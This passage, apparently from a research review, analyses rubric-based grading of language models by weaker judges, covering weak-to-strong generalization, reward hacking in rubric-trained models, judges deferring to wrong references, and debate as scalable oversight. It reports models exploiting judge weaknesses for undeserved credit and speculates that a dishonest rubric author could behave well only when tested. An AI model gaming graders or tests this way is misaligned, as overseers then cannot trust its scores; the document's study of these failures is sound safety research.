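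None of these judges had a question-specific rubric, so the losses are in d, the rate at which J detects flaws unaided. The study doesn't test whether a rubric's coverage falls in the same way. Only the two 8B judges were clearly weaker than the newer models, since Mistral-24B belongs to the stronger group.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The hope that a weak supervisor could still be useful to a stronger model owes much to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors who will one day oversee models more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

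1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a follow-up, writes as

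$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5, because the student has closed half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

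The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. The PGR was only about 10% for reward modelling, the task most like judging, in which the student learns to predict which of several answers people prefer.

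Burns and colleagues attribute the effect to abilities the student already has. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities the task requires.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later described the limits more precisely. It proves bounds that depend on how well the weak supervisor generalizes and how well calibrated it is, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. For tasks with numerical outputs, it shows that under certain assumptions the student outperforms the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

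### A weak model that only criticises

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the weak model only to suggest what to reconsider in the strong model's answer, such as a missing condition or an unchecked boundary case, and not to label or judge the answer. The strong model then revises its answer.

Phi-4-14B, with the much smaller Phi-4-mini as its critic, improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of two problems out of 60.

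These comparisons don't show how much the criticism itself contributed, because the baseline model never got to revise its answers. Another test suggests that on IFEval the chance to revise mattered most. When Jin and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts and counted a success if any of them was right, it scored 77.8% without a critic and 90.8% with one. It still scored 88.0% when they reused a single critique for all the attempts, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The content of the critique clearly mattered on GPQA Diamond, where the model scored 83.8% without a critic, 90.4% with one and 83.3% with the reused critique.

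Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as though they had received the critique. This raised accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. The training used only those of the weak critic's critiques that were followed by a correct revised answer, and someone has to know the correct answer to select them.

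A rubric can give the same kind of direction before the answer exists. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a 4B model to write rubrics for creative and other open-ended writing, and much larger DeepSeek models used its criteria to revise their texts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's revisions scored 0.864 with these criteria and 0.838 with human-curated ones. This is some evidence that a weak author can help a stronger writer. But the 4B model had learned from 19,000 rubrics written by a 32B model, and the result shows how well its criteria guided the writing, not how accurately a judge could grade with them.

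### A better student doesn't make the scores more accurate

In weak-to-strong generalization, a student learns from unreliable labels and supplies the knowledge the labels lack. In rubric grading with m > a ≥ j, M has that knowledge, but J does the grading, with only A's criteria and its own lesser ability to rely on.

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its student gets the same 70 right and 10 more. Graded against the supervisor's answers, the student scores 90, because the two agree on the 70 questions both got right and the 20 both got wrong. If the student then improves until it gets everything right, its score drops to 70. Burns and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could tell that their students had improved. An author with only its own answers might take the falling score as a sign that the student was getting worse.

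A closer parallel would be to train a strong model as the judge on the weak author's verdicts. The judge might then become more accurate than the author. But J would then be stronger than A, which is a different ordering, and the results for reward modelling suggest the gain would be small.

The analogy works better when the scores are used to train M, because M can learn more from them than A knew. Whether it does depends on the kind of errors in the scores. If J's errors are random, and it credits right answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, one verdict in five is wrong. Right answers still earn 0.6 more on average, so training will favour them over many questions. But the errors are systematic if A always loads the heaviest crates first. Its rubrics then penalise the better loading every time, so more training makes M more likely to adopt A's method.

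Burns and colleagues found both tendencies. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and students did better when those errors were hard to imitate. But students also overfitted to the labels. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher at the best stopping point than at the end of training, but finding that point requires correct labels. A rubric may be riskier here than a set of labels, because a mistaken criterion makes the error explicit and applies it to every answer.

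A's criterion is most likely to draw out knowledge that A lacks when M has that knowledge, the criterion leaves the content open, and J can check what M supplies. In the bicarbonate case, a weak author could require the answer to state the main danger of the treatment it recommends and cite a source that J can consult. A doesn't need to know that rapid correction is dangerous. If M has that knowledge, it must include the danger to meet the criterion, and it may reconsider the 780 mEq as a result. Without the source requirement, J might credit any plausible-sounding danger, and a model in training could learn to make one up.

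## What changes when the model is trained to satisfy the rubric?

In one-off grading, J's scores have no effect on M's answers. If J wrongly credits one unmet criterion in ten, the scores are all a little too high, but the ranking of the answers barely changes. Training, by contrast, makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so whatever earned the points becomes more common, whether or not J was right to give them.

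In the bicarbonate example, a generous judge gave 3 points for a criterion that the answer only half met. That is a small mistake in a single grading, but over hundreds of training steps M can learn to meet only the first half of such criteria.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M's answers meet 40% of the criteria and J wrongly credits a tenth of the rest, for a score of 46%. After training, M meets 45% of the criteria but also gets undeserved credit on 60% of the rest. The score rises to 78%, but only 5 points of the 32-point rise are real. In the detection formula, s has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, although the judge and the rubric are the same as before. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

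Random mistakes do much less harm, because M can't learn to cause them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

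### The same rubrics under two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions with automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and much more expensive open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 periodically graded the model's answers, but its grades were not used for training. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

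Even the weaker judge is more capable than the 7B model, as it was in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so this should be one of the safer capability orderings.

To measure how much of M's progress was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

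$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test questions. For criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, $n_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $r_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. If the judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 130 of those credits, the rate is 65%.

| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
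|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 19–28% |

The 65% is the undeserved share of new credit, not of all credit. Some of the rise may come from M having fewer criteria left that it can learn to meet properly, which makes the judge's errors a larger share of what is new. On the other hand, the rate leaves out every wrong credit that even one panel member accepted. M still improved under the weak judge, as its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

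GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Besides crediting half-met criteria, they inferred something the answer didn't state (34.6% of cases) or accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic (29.4%). These proportions barely changed during training, so M seems to have exploited the judge's existing weaknesses more, without finding new kinds.

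Which weaknesses M finds depends partly on chance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a much larger judge, Qwen3.5-27B, and planted flaws in the reward by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. It did so soonest when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. With a bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score ended at 36.1, below the 42.8 it had before training and the 47.4 it reached without a planted flaw.

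*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which known weaknesses a model exploits when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges beforehand.

### When the scores part ways

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the two medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
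| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaks at training step 200 and then loses 19% of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but the scores it lists give 19%.) Under the strong judge, the score peaks at step 350 and then declines only slightly. The best gain under the weak judge is about three quarters of the best gain under the strong judge, so a weak judge can still be useful if the developer knows when to stop training.

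The training judge's score does not help find the step where the panel's score is highest, because in every run the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. M writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely M was to write those answers with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities converge as M learns to satisfy the rubric. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

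In the same test, the panel gave the untrained 7B model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the medical rubrics, twice the best score that training achieved without the rubrics in view. The model could therefore already do most of what the rubrics required. It scored low without them mainly because it hadn't guessed what the rubric's author would want.

### Does a stronger model exploit the judge more?

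Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14B and 32B models, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate was much the same for all three sizes, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. Across these sizes, the judge's accuracy seems to have mattered more than the capability gap between it and M. The science runs fit this reading, since GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about twice as often in science as in medicine before training, and the exploitation rate in science was higher from the start.

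In another experiment with the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, weaker models even received more undeserved credit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade their answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini credited criteria that Claude rejected in 40% of cases for the 8B model, 47% for the 4B model and 58% for the 1.7B model. This is probably because a weaker model has fewer legitimate ways to earn the points.

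We can learn little from these results about a model that is clearly more capable than its judge. The 7B model started out less capable than GPT-4o-mini, and the 32B model was perhaps about as capable. Wang and colleagues' experiment gives one reason to expect problems with a more capable M, which could exploit flaws that are too demanding for a weaker one. When asked, their 4B model could produce three of the planted features at least 95% of the time but managed a strict output format only 66% of the time, and it was slower to exploit the bonus for that format.

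### Why fixed answers make judges look interchangeable

In Lin's examination experiment, the choice of judge explained almost none of the variation in marks. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges also look similar on fixed answers. They compared both with human experts' verdicts on answers from older GPT-4 models, using macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
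| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The 4-to-6-point difference on fixed answers is compatible with the sevenfold difference in wrong credits during training, because fixed answers hit a judge's weak spots only by chance. In training, M tries 16 answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that hit a weak spot. Lin's answers came from models that had never trained on those judges' marks. His result supports using a cheap judge to evaluate such models, but it doesn't show that the same judge is reliable enough for training.

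The table also shows that GPT-OSS-120B was about as accurate as the panel by the experts' standard. The panel may therefore share some of that model's mistakes and fail to count them, which would make the exploitation rate too low.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is some guide to its value in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, using a far more accurate answer checker to supply the reward added only 0.8 points. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, as did Mahmoud, Yang and Wang and their colleagues.

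### What a better judge leaves unsolved

Even if a judge applies every criterion correctly, training can make M worse when the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models choose between the 7B model's answers from before and after its medical training under the strong judge, once with the rubrics and once without. The frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

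The panel also rated both versions from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to being correct or to leaving something out. M's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and met many more of the content criteria, but slightly fewer of the others. They also contained more false claims. This increase seems to come mostly from their length, because the share of claims that were false barely correlated with the number of content criteria an answer met.

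A rubric author can easily list what a good answer should mention, but will struggle to foresee every way it could go wrong. An author who studies M's answers before training may see no need for a criterion against padding or doubtful extra claims, because M doesn't yet produce many. Training then rewards those faults. Coverage in the detection formula falls as M changes, even if A was much stronger than M when it wrote the rubric.

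The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench give more weight to faults (22.5%). On HealthBench's questions, the two versions showed a similar pattern, but the overall decline was much smaller, from 4.64 to 4.41. Training didn't use these rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show that training with them would have done less damage.

The comparison without rubrics still used written criteria. Its instructions were to consider the five specific qualities in the table, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects a difference between two written standards, and no human chose between the answers. But most patients would probably share the second standard, which the training rubrics barely included.

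A stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the rubrics, its ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even with the strong judge in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

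### Changing the criteria during training

One way to avoid giving M a stable target is to vary the rubric during training. Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step and score all the answers to a question on the ones that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to score highest.

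They tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The scores below are Claude Sonnet 4.6's averages for the 8B model over steps 400 to 600, on questions from outside the training data:

| Field | All criteria | Half of them dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the best result. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% and the run with dropout at 69.8%, and both then lost more than 16 points. A developer who could occasionally check results with a stronger judge would do better to stop the ordinary run at its peak than to let the run with dropout continue past its own.

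The medical gain may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B model on medical questions twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second. Without dropout, it scored 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to dismiss as noise. Dropping similar criteria together, so that no near-copy of a dropped criterion remains to reward the same trick, raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their comparisons.

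*RuACT* (2026) revises criteria that no longer affect M's training. The training method compares answers to the same question, so a criterion that all or none of them meet adds the same amount to every score and has no effect. When Qwen3-4B was trained on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, all eight answers met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%.

When every answer meets a criterion, RuACT has a model propose narrower versions and keeps those that distinguish between the current answers, which then share the original's weight. When no answer meets a criterion, M can often meet it if prompted to. The untrained model met such criteria 1% of the time, and 91% of the time when they were added to the prompt. RuACT therefore shows the criterion to a frozen copy of M and trains M to imitate the copy's predictions, but only if seeing the criterion leads to an answer that outscores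 every answer written without it.

The narrower criteria raised the average score across four medical and science benchmarks from 56.5% with ordinary training to 59.1% for the 4B model, and from 45.0% to 47.2% for a 1.7B model. They also slightly increased agreement between the rewards and an independent judge's view of quality, from 57.7% to 60.8%.

*RuACT* doesn't report how much of the new credit was undeserved. Its runs also lasted only 200 steps, whereas the decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run began around step 240. Neither dropout nor RuACT adds the penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found missing, since dropout only removes criteria and RuACT works from those already in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific faults or updating the rubric as M changes, but they tested neither.

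## When does rubric grading amount to trusting the author?

In the medical training runs, even a fairly accurate judge could only enforce the standard that the rubrics gave it. With a weak enough judge, rubric grading may add no oversight of its own and only pass on the author's opinion. The argument for this has five steps:

1. J credits each criterion that the answer appears to meet, and a formula turns the credits into a score.
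2. If J can't tell whether a criterion is right, it enforces a wrong one as readily as a right one.
3. If J can't notice what the rubric leaves out, a flaw that no criterion names has no effect on the score.
4. The score then depends only on the author's text and on how well the answer matches that text on the surface. Any other judge that reads equally well would give the same score.
5. Anyone who relies on the score is therefore relying on A. J can make the result worse by misreading, but it can't correct A.

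Suppose A wrongly thinks that the bicarbonate patient should get all 780 mEq within four hours and writes this into the rubric. If J has no medical knowledge, it will pass the dangerous answer and fail the safe one, even if it reads everything correctly. In the detection formula, u is then 0, so J catches flaws at the rate c × s, where A sets c and s measures only how well J reads.

Even then, J is useful for checking whether M's answer meets the standard, but it can't check the standard itself. Step 4 also fails for any criterion that requires J to consult something outside the rubric, such as a program it can run, because the verdict then depends on a fact that A did not supply.

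### Competence, honesty and independence

Relying on the rubric author can be sensible, but only if the author knows what a good answer needs (competence), writes it down (honesty), and doesn't share the evaluated model's mistakes (independence).

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has no criterion about overcorrection. The author may not know of the danger, or may know of it and have left it out. Or the author may be the same model as the one being evaluated, and both may have overlooked the danger for the same reason. The judge sees the same rubric in all three cases, so it can't tell from the rubric which one occurred.

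A more capable author or a reference answer can make up for an author's lack of knowledge, but not for dishonesty, and a more capable author could hide an omission better. Questions with known answers can measure the author's competence, but a dishonest author that recognised the test could write good rubrics for it and poor ones elsewhere. Greater capability also doesn't make an author more independent, and may make it less so.

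Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the real models agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5.

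Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers by 39 models to hard questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

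These judges had no rubric, so they relied on their own knowledge for the standard. In rubric grading the author sets the standard, so A's resemblance to M probably matters more than J's. Using a different company's model as the author may not help much. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that trend continues, the most knowledgeable authors will also be the most likely to share a strong model's blind spots. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has repeated the measurement on rubrics.

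### Leaving out one class of flaw

An otherwise good rubric can omit one kind of flaw, such as dangerous drug interactions. Coverage for that kind is then 0, and J's detection rate falls to u. With the earlier invented numbers, J would catch 30 of every 100 such flaws with the rubric and 40 without it. If J graded one rubric criterion at a time, it would catch almost none.

Overall figures can hide the omission of a whole class of flaws. Suppose drug interactions make up a tenth of all flaws, and the rubric omits them but covers 78% of the rest. Total coverage is still about 0.70, and J still catches about 68 flaws in 100, the same as if the omissions were scattered at random. The rubric therefore looks ordinary unless someone measures its coverage of drug interactions separately.

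To do that, someone has to think of the class. An easier precaution is to have J grade each answer twice, once with the rubric and once without, and flag the answer if J finds a fault either time. J would then catch at least 40 of the 100 omitted flaws. More good answers would fail as well, but the answers that failed only without the rubric could help identify missing criteria.

A rubric's author may omit a criterion out of ignorance or dishonesty, or may think of it and then discard it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) draws a large pool of possible criteria from the task's instructions and source documents and then selects a usable subset. According to its title, the limit is in ranking the criteria, not generating them. If this holds widely, the author thought of many of the missing criteria and dropped them, and a reviewer could find them by asking for the discarded list.

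### Do judges follow the author?

The argument assumes that the judge enforces whatever the rubric author writes. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reference answers. The study took questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake. Thirteen judges were told to mark by the reference supplied, and each marked two candidate answers per question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

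The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference on SciQ, a set of science questions where judges deviated most:

| Judge | Right reference → random wrong one | Right reference → plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
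| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

With a wrong reference, a judge that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would score close to 0, because it would grade both candidates incorrectly. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. The typical error was to reject a candidate that matched the wrong reference, so GPT-4o's 49.8% probably means that it often accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. Llama scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference.

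When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the gap nearly vanished. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the replacement contradicted their own answer. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's gap on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the gap to 66.2, though this usually reduced the gap when the replacements were plausible mistakes.

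Rubric grading can amount to trusting the author even when the judge is capable, as GPT-5's results show. The study kept only replacement references that conflicted with the judge's own answer, so GPT-5 could have detected the error, but it still graded by the wrong reference. A capable judge that follows the reference anyway passes on the author's errors, as does a judge that can't detect them.

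Judges also resisted random replacements much more than plausible ones. Oversight most needs judges to resist a competent author's mistakes, but those mistakes are likely to be plausible, so judges would resist them less.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, changed the rubric instead of the reference. They collected over 1,300 proofs by five models for 272 university mathematics problems and had experts grade them, with two rubrics for each problem. One let a proof skip steps an expert would find obvious, and the other also penalised advanced theorems that the course had not covered. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second.

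Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model graded by its own standard of a correct proof instead of the rubric. The experts had used only the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second should have agreed with them less. The average marks did fall slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 for the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro. But a false proof fails under both rubrics, so most of the marks should have stayed the same. The experiment shows that a few extra rules had little effect on this judge, but not how it would have marked with no rubric or a very different one.

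Judges also fill in what a rubric leaves open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) had six open models compare pairs of answers on five yes-or-no criteria. They were told to name a winner only if one answer did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. All six handled the clear cases, but when each answer was better on something, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a judge picked the same winner with the answers in either order, that answer met more criteria, although the rule forbade counting. If A doesn't state how to trade one criterion against another, J will choose a trade-off that the verdict doesn't reveal.

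### When is disobedience a protection?

The judge's tendency to fall back on its own knowledge protected the grading in one of these experiments and damaged it in the other. With swapped references, the author's text was wrong, and a judge that used its own knowledge did not credit false answers. In the mathematics study, experts had revised the rubrics until they matched the experts' standards, but the judges applied laxer standards of their own. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

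When a judge J disagrees with a rubric's author A about a criterion, J can't know in advance which of them is right. Suppose A is right on 95 criteria in 100, J is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32 criteria on average, and A will be right on 28.5 of those. If J overrode A every time, it would correct 3.5 criteria and get 28.5 wrong that A had right. A weaker judge should therefore usually defer to a stronger author, and overriding the author helps only if the judge can pick out the few disagreements where it is right.

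Some evidence suggests that judges already do this. In the swapped-reference study, judges overrode the reference most often on long-settled facts and least often on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is more likely to be out of date. But *Do Before You Judge* notes that a confidently wrong judge may penalise correct answers.

In ordinary grading, it isn't always clear whether the rubric's author or the judge is right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro credited an answer in English because the user's prompt was in English. The paper counts this as a judge error, and it is one if the rubric reflected what the user wanted. But if the rubric's author required Chinese by mistake, the judge was right to credit the answer.

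### One strong adviser, or two

A weak judge using a strong author's rubric is like a person who relies on one expert's advice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced a test of this situation called consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer to a judge who knows less. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. Debate was first proposed as a way to train models, but comparing it with consultancy also shows how adding a second expert affects a weak judge.

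In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro advise weaker judges, including GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, on nine sets of two-option questions. In the version closest to rubric grading, Gemini selected one answer as correct and argued for it. Its answer was right on 84% of the questions where it and the judge had the same information. Its arguments convinced the judges about equally whether its answer was right or wrong.

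A judge that accepts or rejects recommendations regardless of their merit adds nothing to its adviser. If the adviser is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts nine recommendations in ten, the judge will be right 77% of the time (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 16), compared with 84% if it accepted everything.

The judges noticed many more of the wrong recommendations when a second model argued the other side, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped little or not at all compared with giving the judge no advice, unless the advisers could see an article that the judge couldn't. In those tasks, the advisers quoted the article, a tool confirmed that the quotes were real, and debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the whole article helped more than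 any adviser did.

Newer studies mostly agree. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from one consultant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that consultancy lowered its judges' accuracy while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

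The benefit of a second adviser depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), moving from consultancy to debate reduced errors by 7.4 points for one pairing of Qwen3.5 models but by only 1.2 points for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The Qwen judge began to check points the critic raised. The gpt-oss judge mostly deferred to the critic as one more opinion, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same.

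A rubric author should be safer than a consultant because it usually writes before it sees the answer and has no side to defend. This difference shrinks when the author and the evaluated model are the same model, which then supplies both the answer and the standard for judging it. Omission is a risk in both arrangements. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people make many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

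### A judge that can reject the rubric

J can act as a check on A if it learns when to set a rubric aside. *C2* trained judges to do this, using pairs of answers where the better one was already known. For each pair, the judge's base model wrote 16 rubrics, and *C2* kept the two that pushed the model most strongly towards the right answer and towards the wrong one. The judge then learned to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. In use, if it labels a rubric misleading, it judges again without one.

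They tested this on 300 pairs, with good and bad rubrics mixed in different proportions. Accuracy was:

| Judge | 90% good rubrics | 10% good rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, able to reject | 76% | 70% |
| Tulu3-8B, ordinary | 53% | 39% |
| Tulu3-8B, able to reject | 51% | 46% |

Rejecting bad rubrics can't explain all of Qwen's gain. The ordinary Qwen judge scored 61.0% on these pairs with no rubric, so a judge that only rejected bad rubrics should have ended up near that figure. The extra training probably made Qwen a better judge in general. Tulu3, the weaker model, scored 46% with mostly bad rubrics, below the 50.3% its ordinary version scored with none. It also seems to have rejected some useful rubrics.

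The training relied on known preferences, so J's ability to reject a rubric came partly from whoever supplied them. J also accepts or rejects each rubric as a whole, so one with twelve sound criteria and one dangerous omission may well look helpful. This makes the method better suited to catching wrong criteria than missing ones.

### Evidence that the judge can verify

A can also give J a reason to believe each criterion. For the line about overcorrection, A could quote a treatment guideline, and J could look up the passage and confirm that it supports the line without already knowing any medicine. A would still choose what to quote, so the evidence can show that a criterion is sound but not that the list is complete. The article experiments suggest that J may do better still if it can read the whole guideline.

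### A second author

If two authors each cover 70% of the flaws and miss flaws independently of each other, their combined rubric covers 91%. With the earlier numbers, that is just enough for J to catch as many flaws as A would by reading the answers itself. If the authors' omissions overlap as much as a CAPA of 0.5 implies, the combined rubric covers only about 80%.

Merging the rubrics also merges their bad criteria. If each rubric wrongly fails a fifth of good answers through invalid criteria, and these errors are independent, the merged rubric wrongly fails 36%. Even with fully independent authors, J would then catch 80% of flawed answers and fail 34% of good ones, a difference of 0.46. The difference with one author was 0.475, so the second author's extra coverage would bring no net gain. It would be better to keep the criteria that both authors wrote and have a person review those that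 only one wrote.

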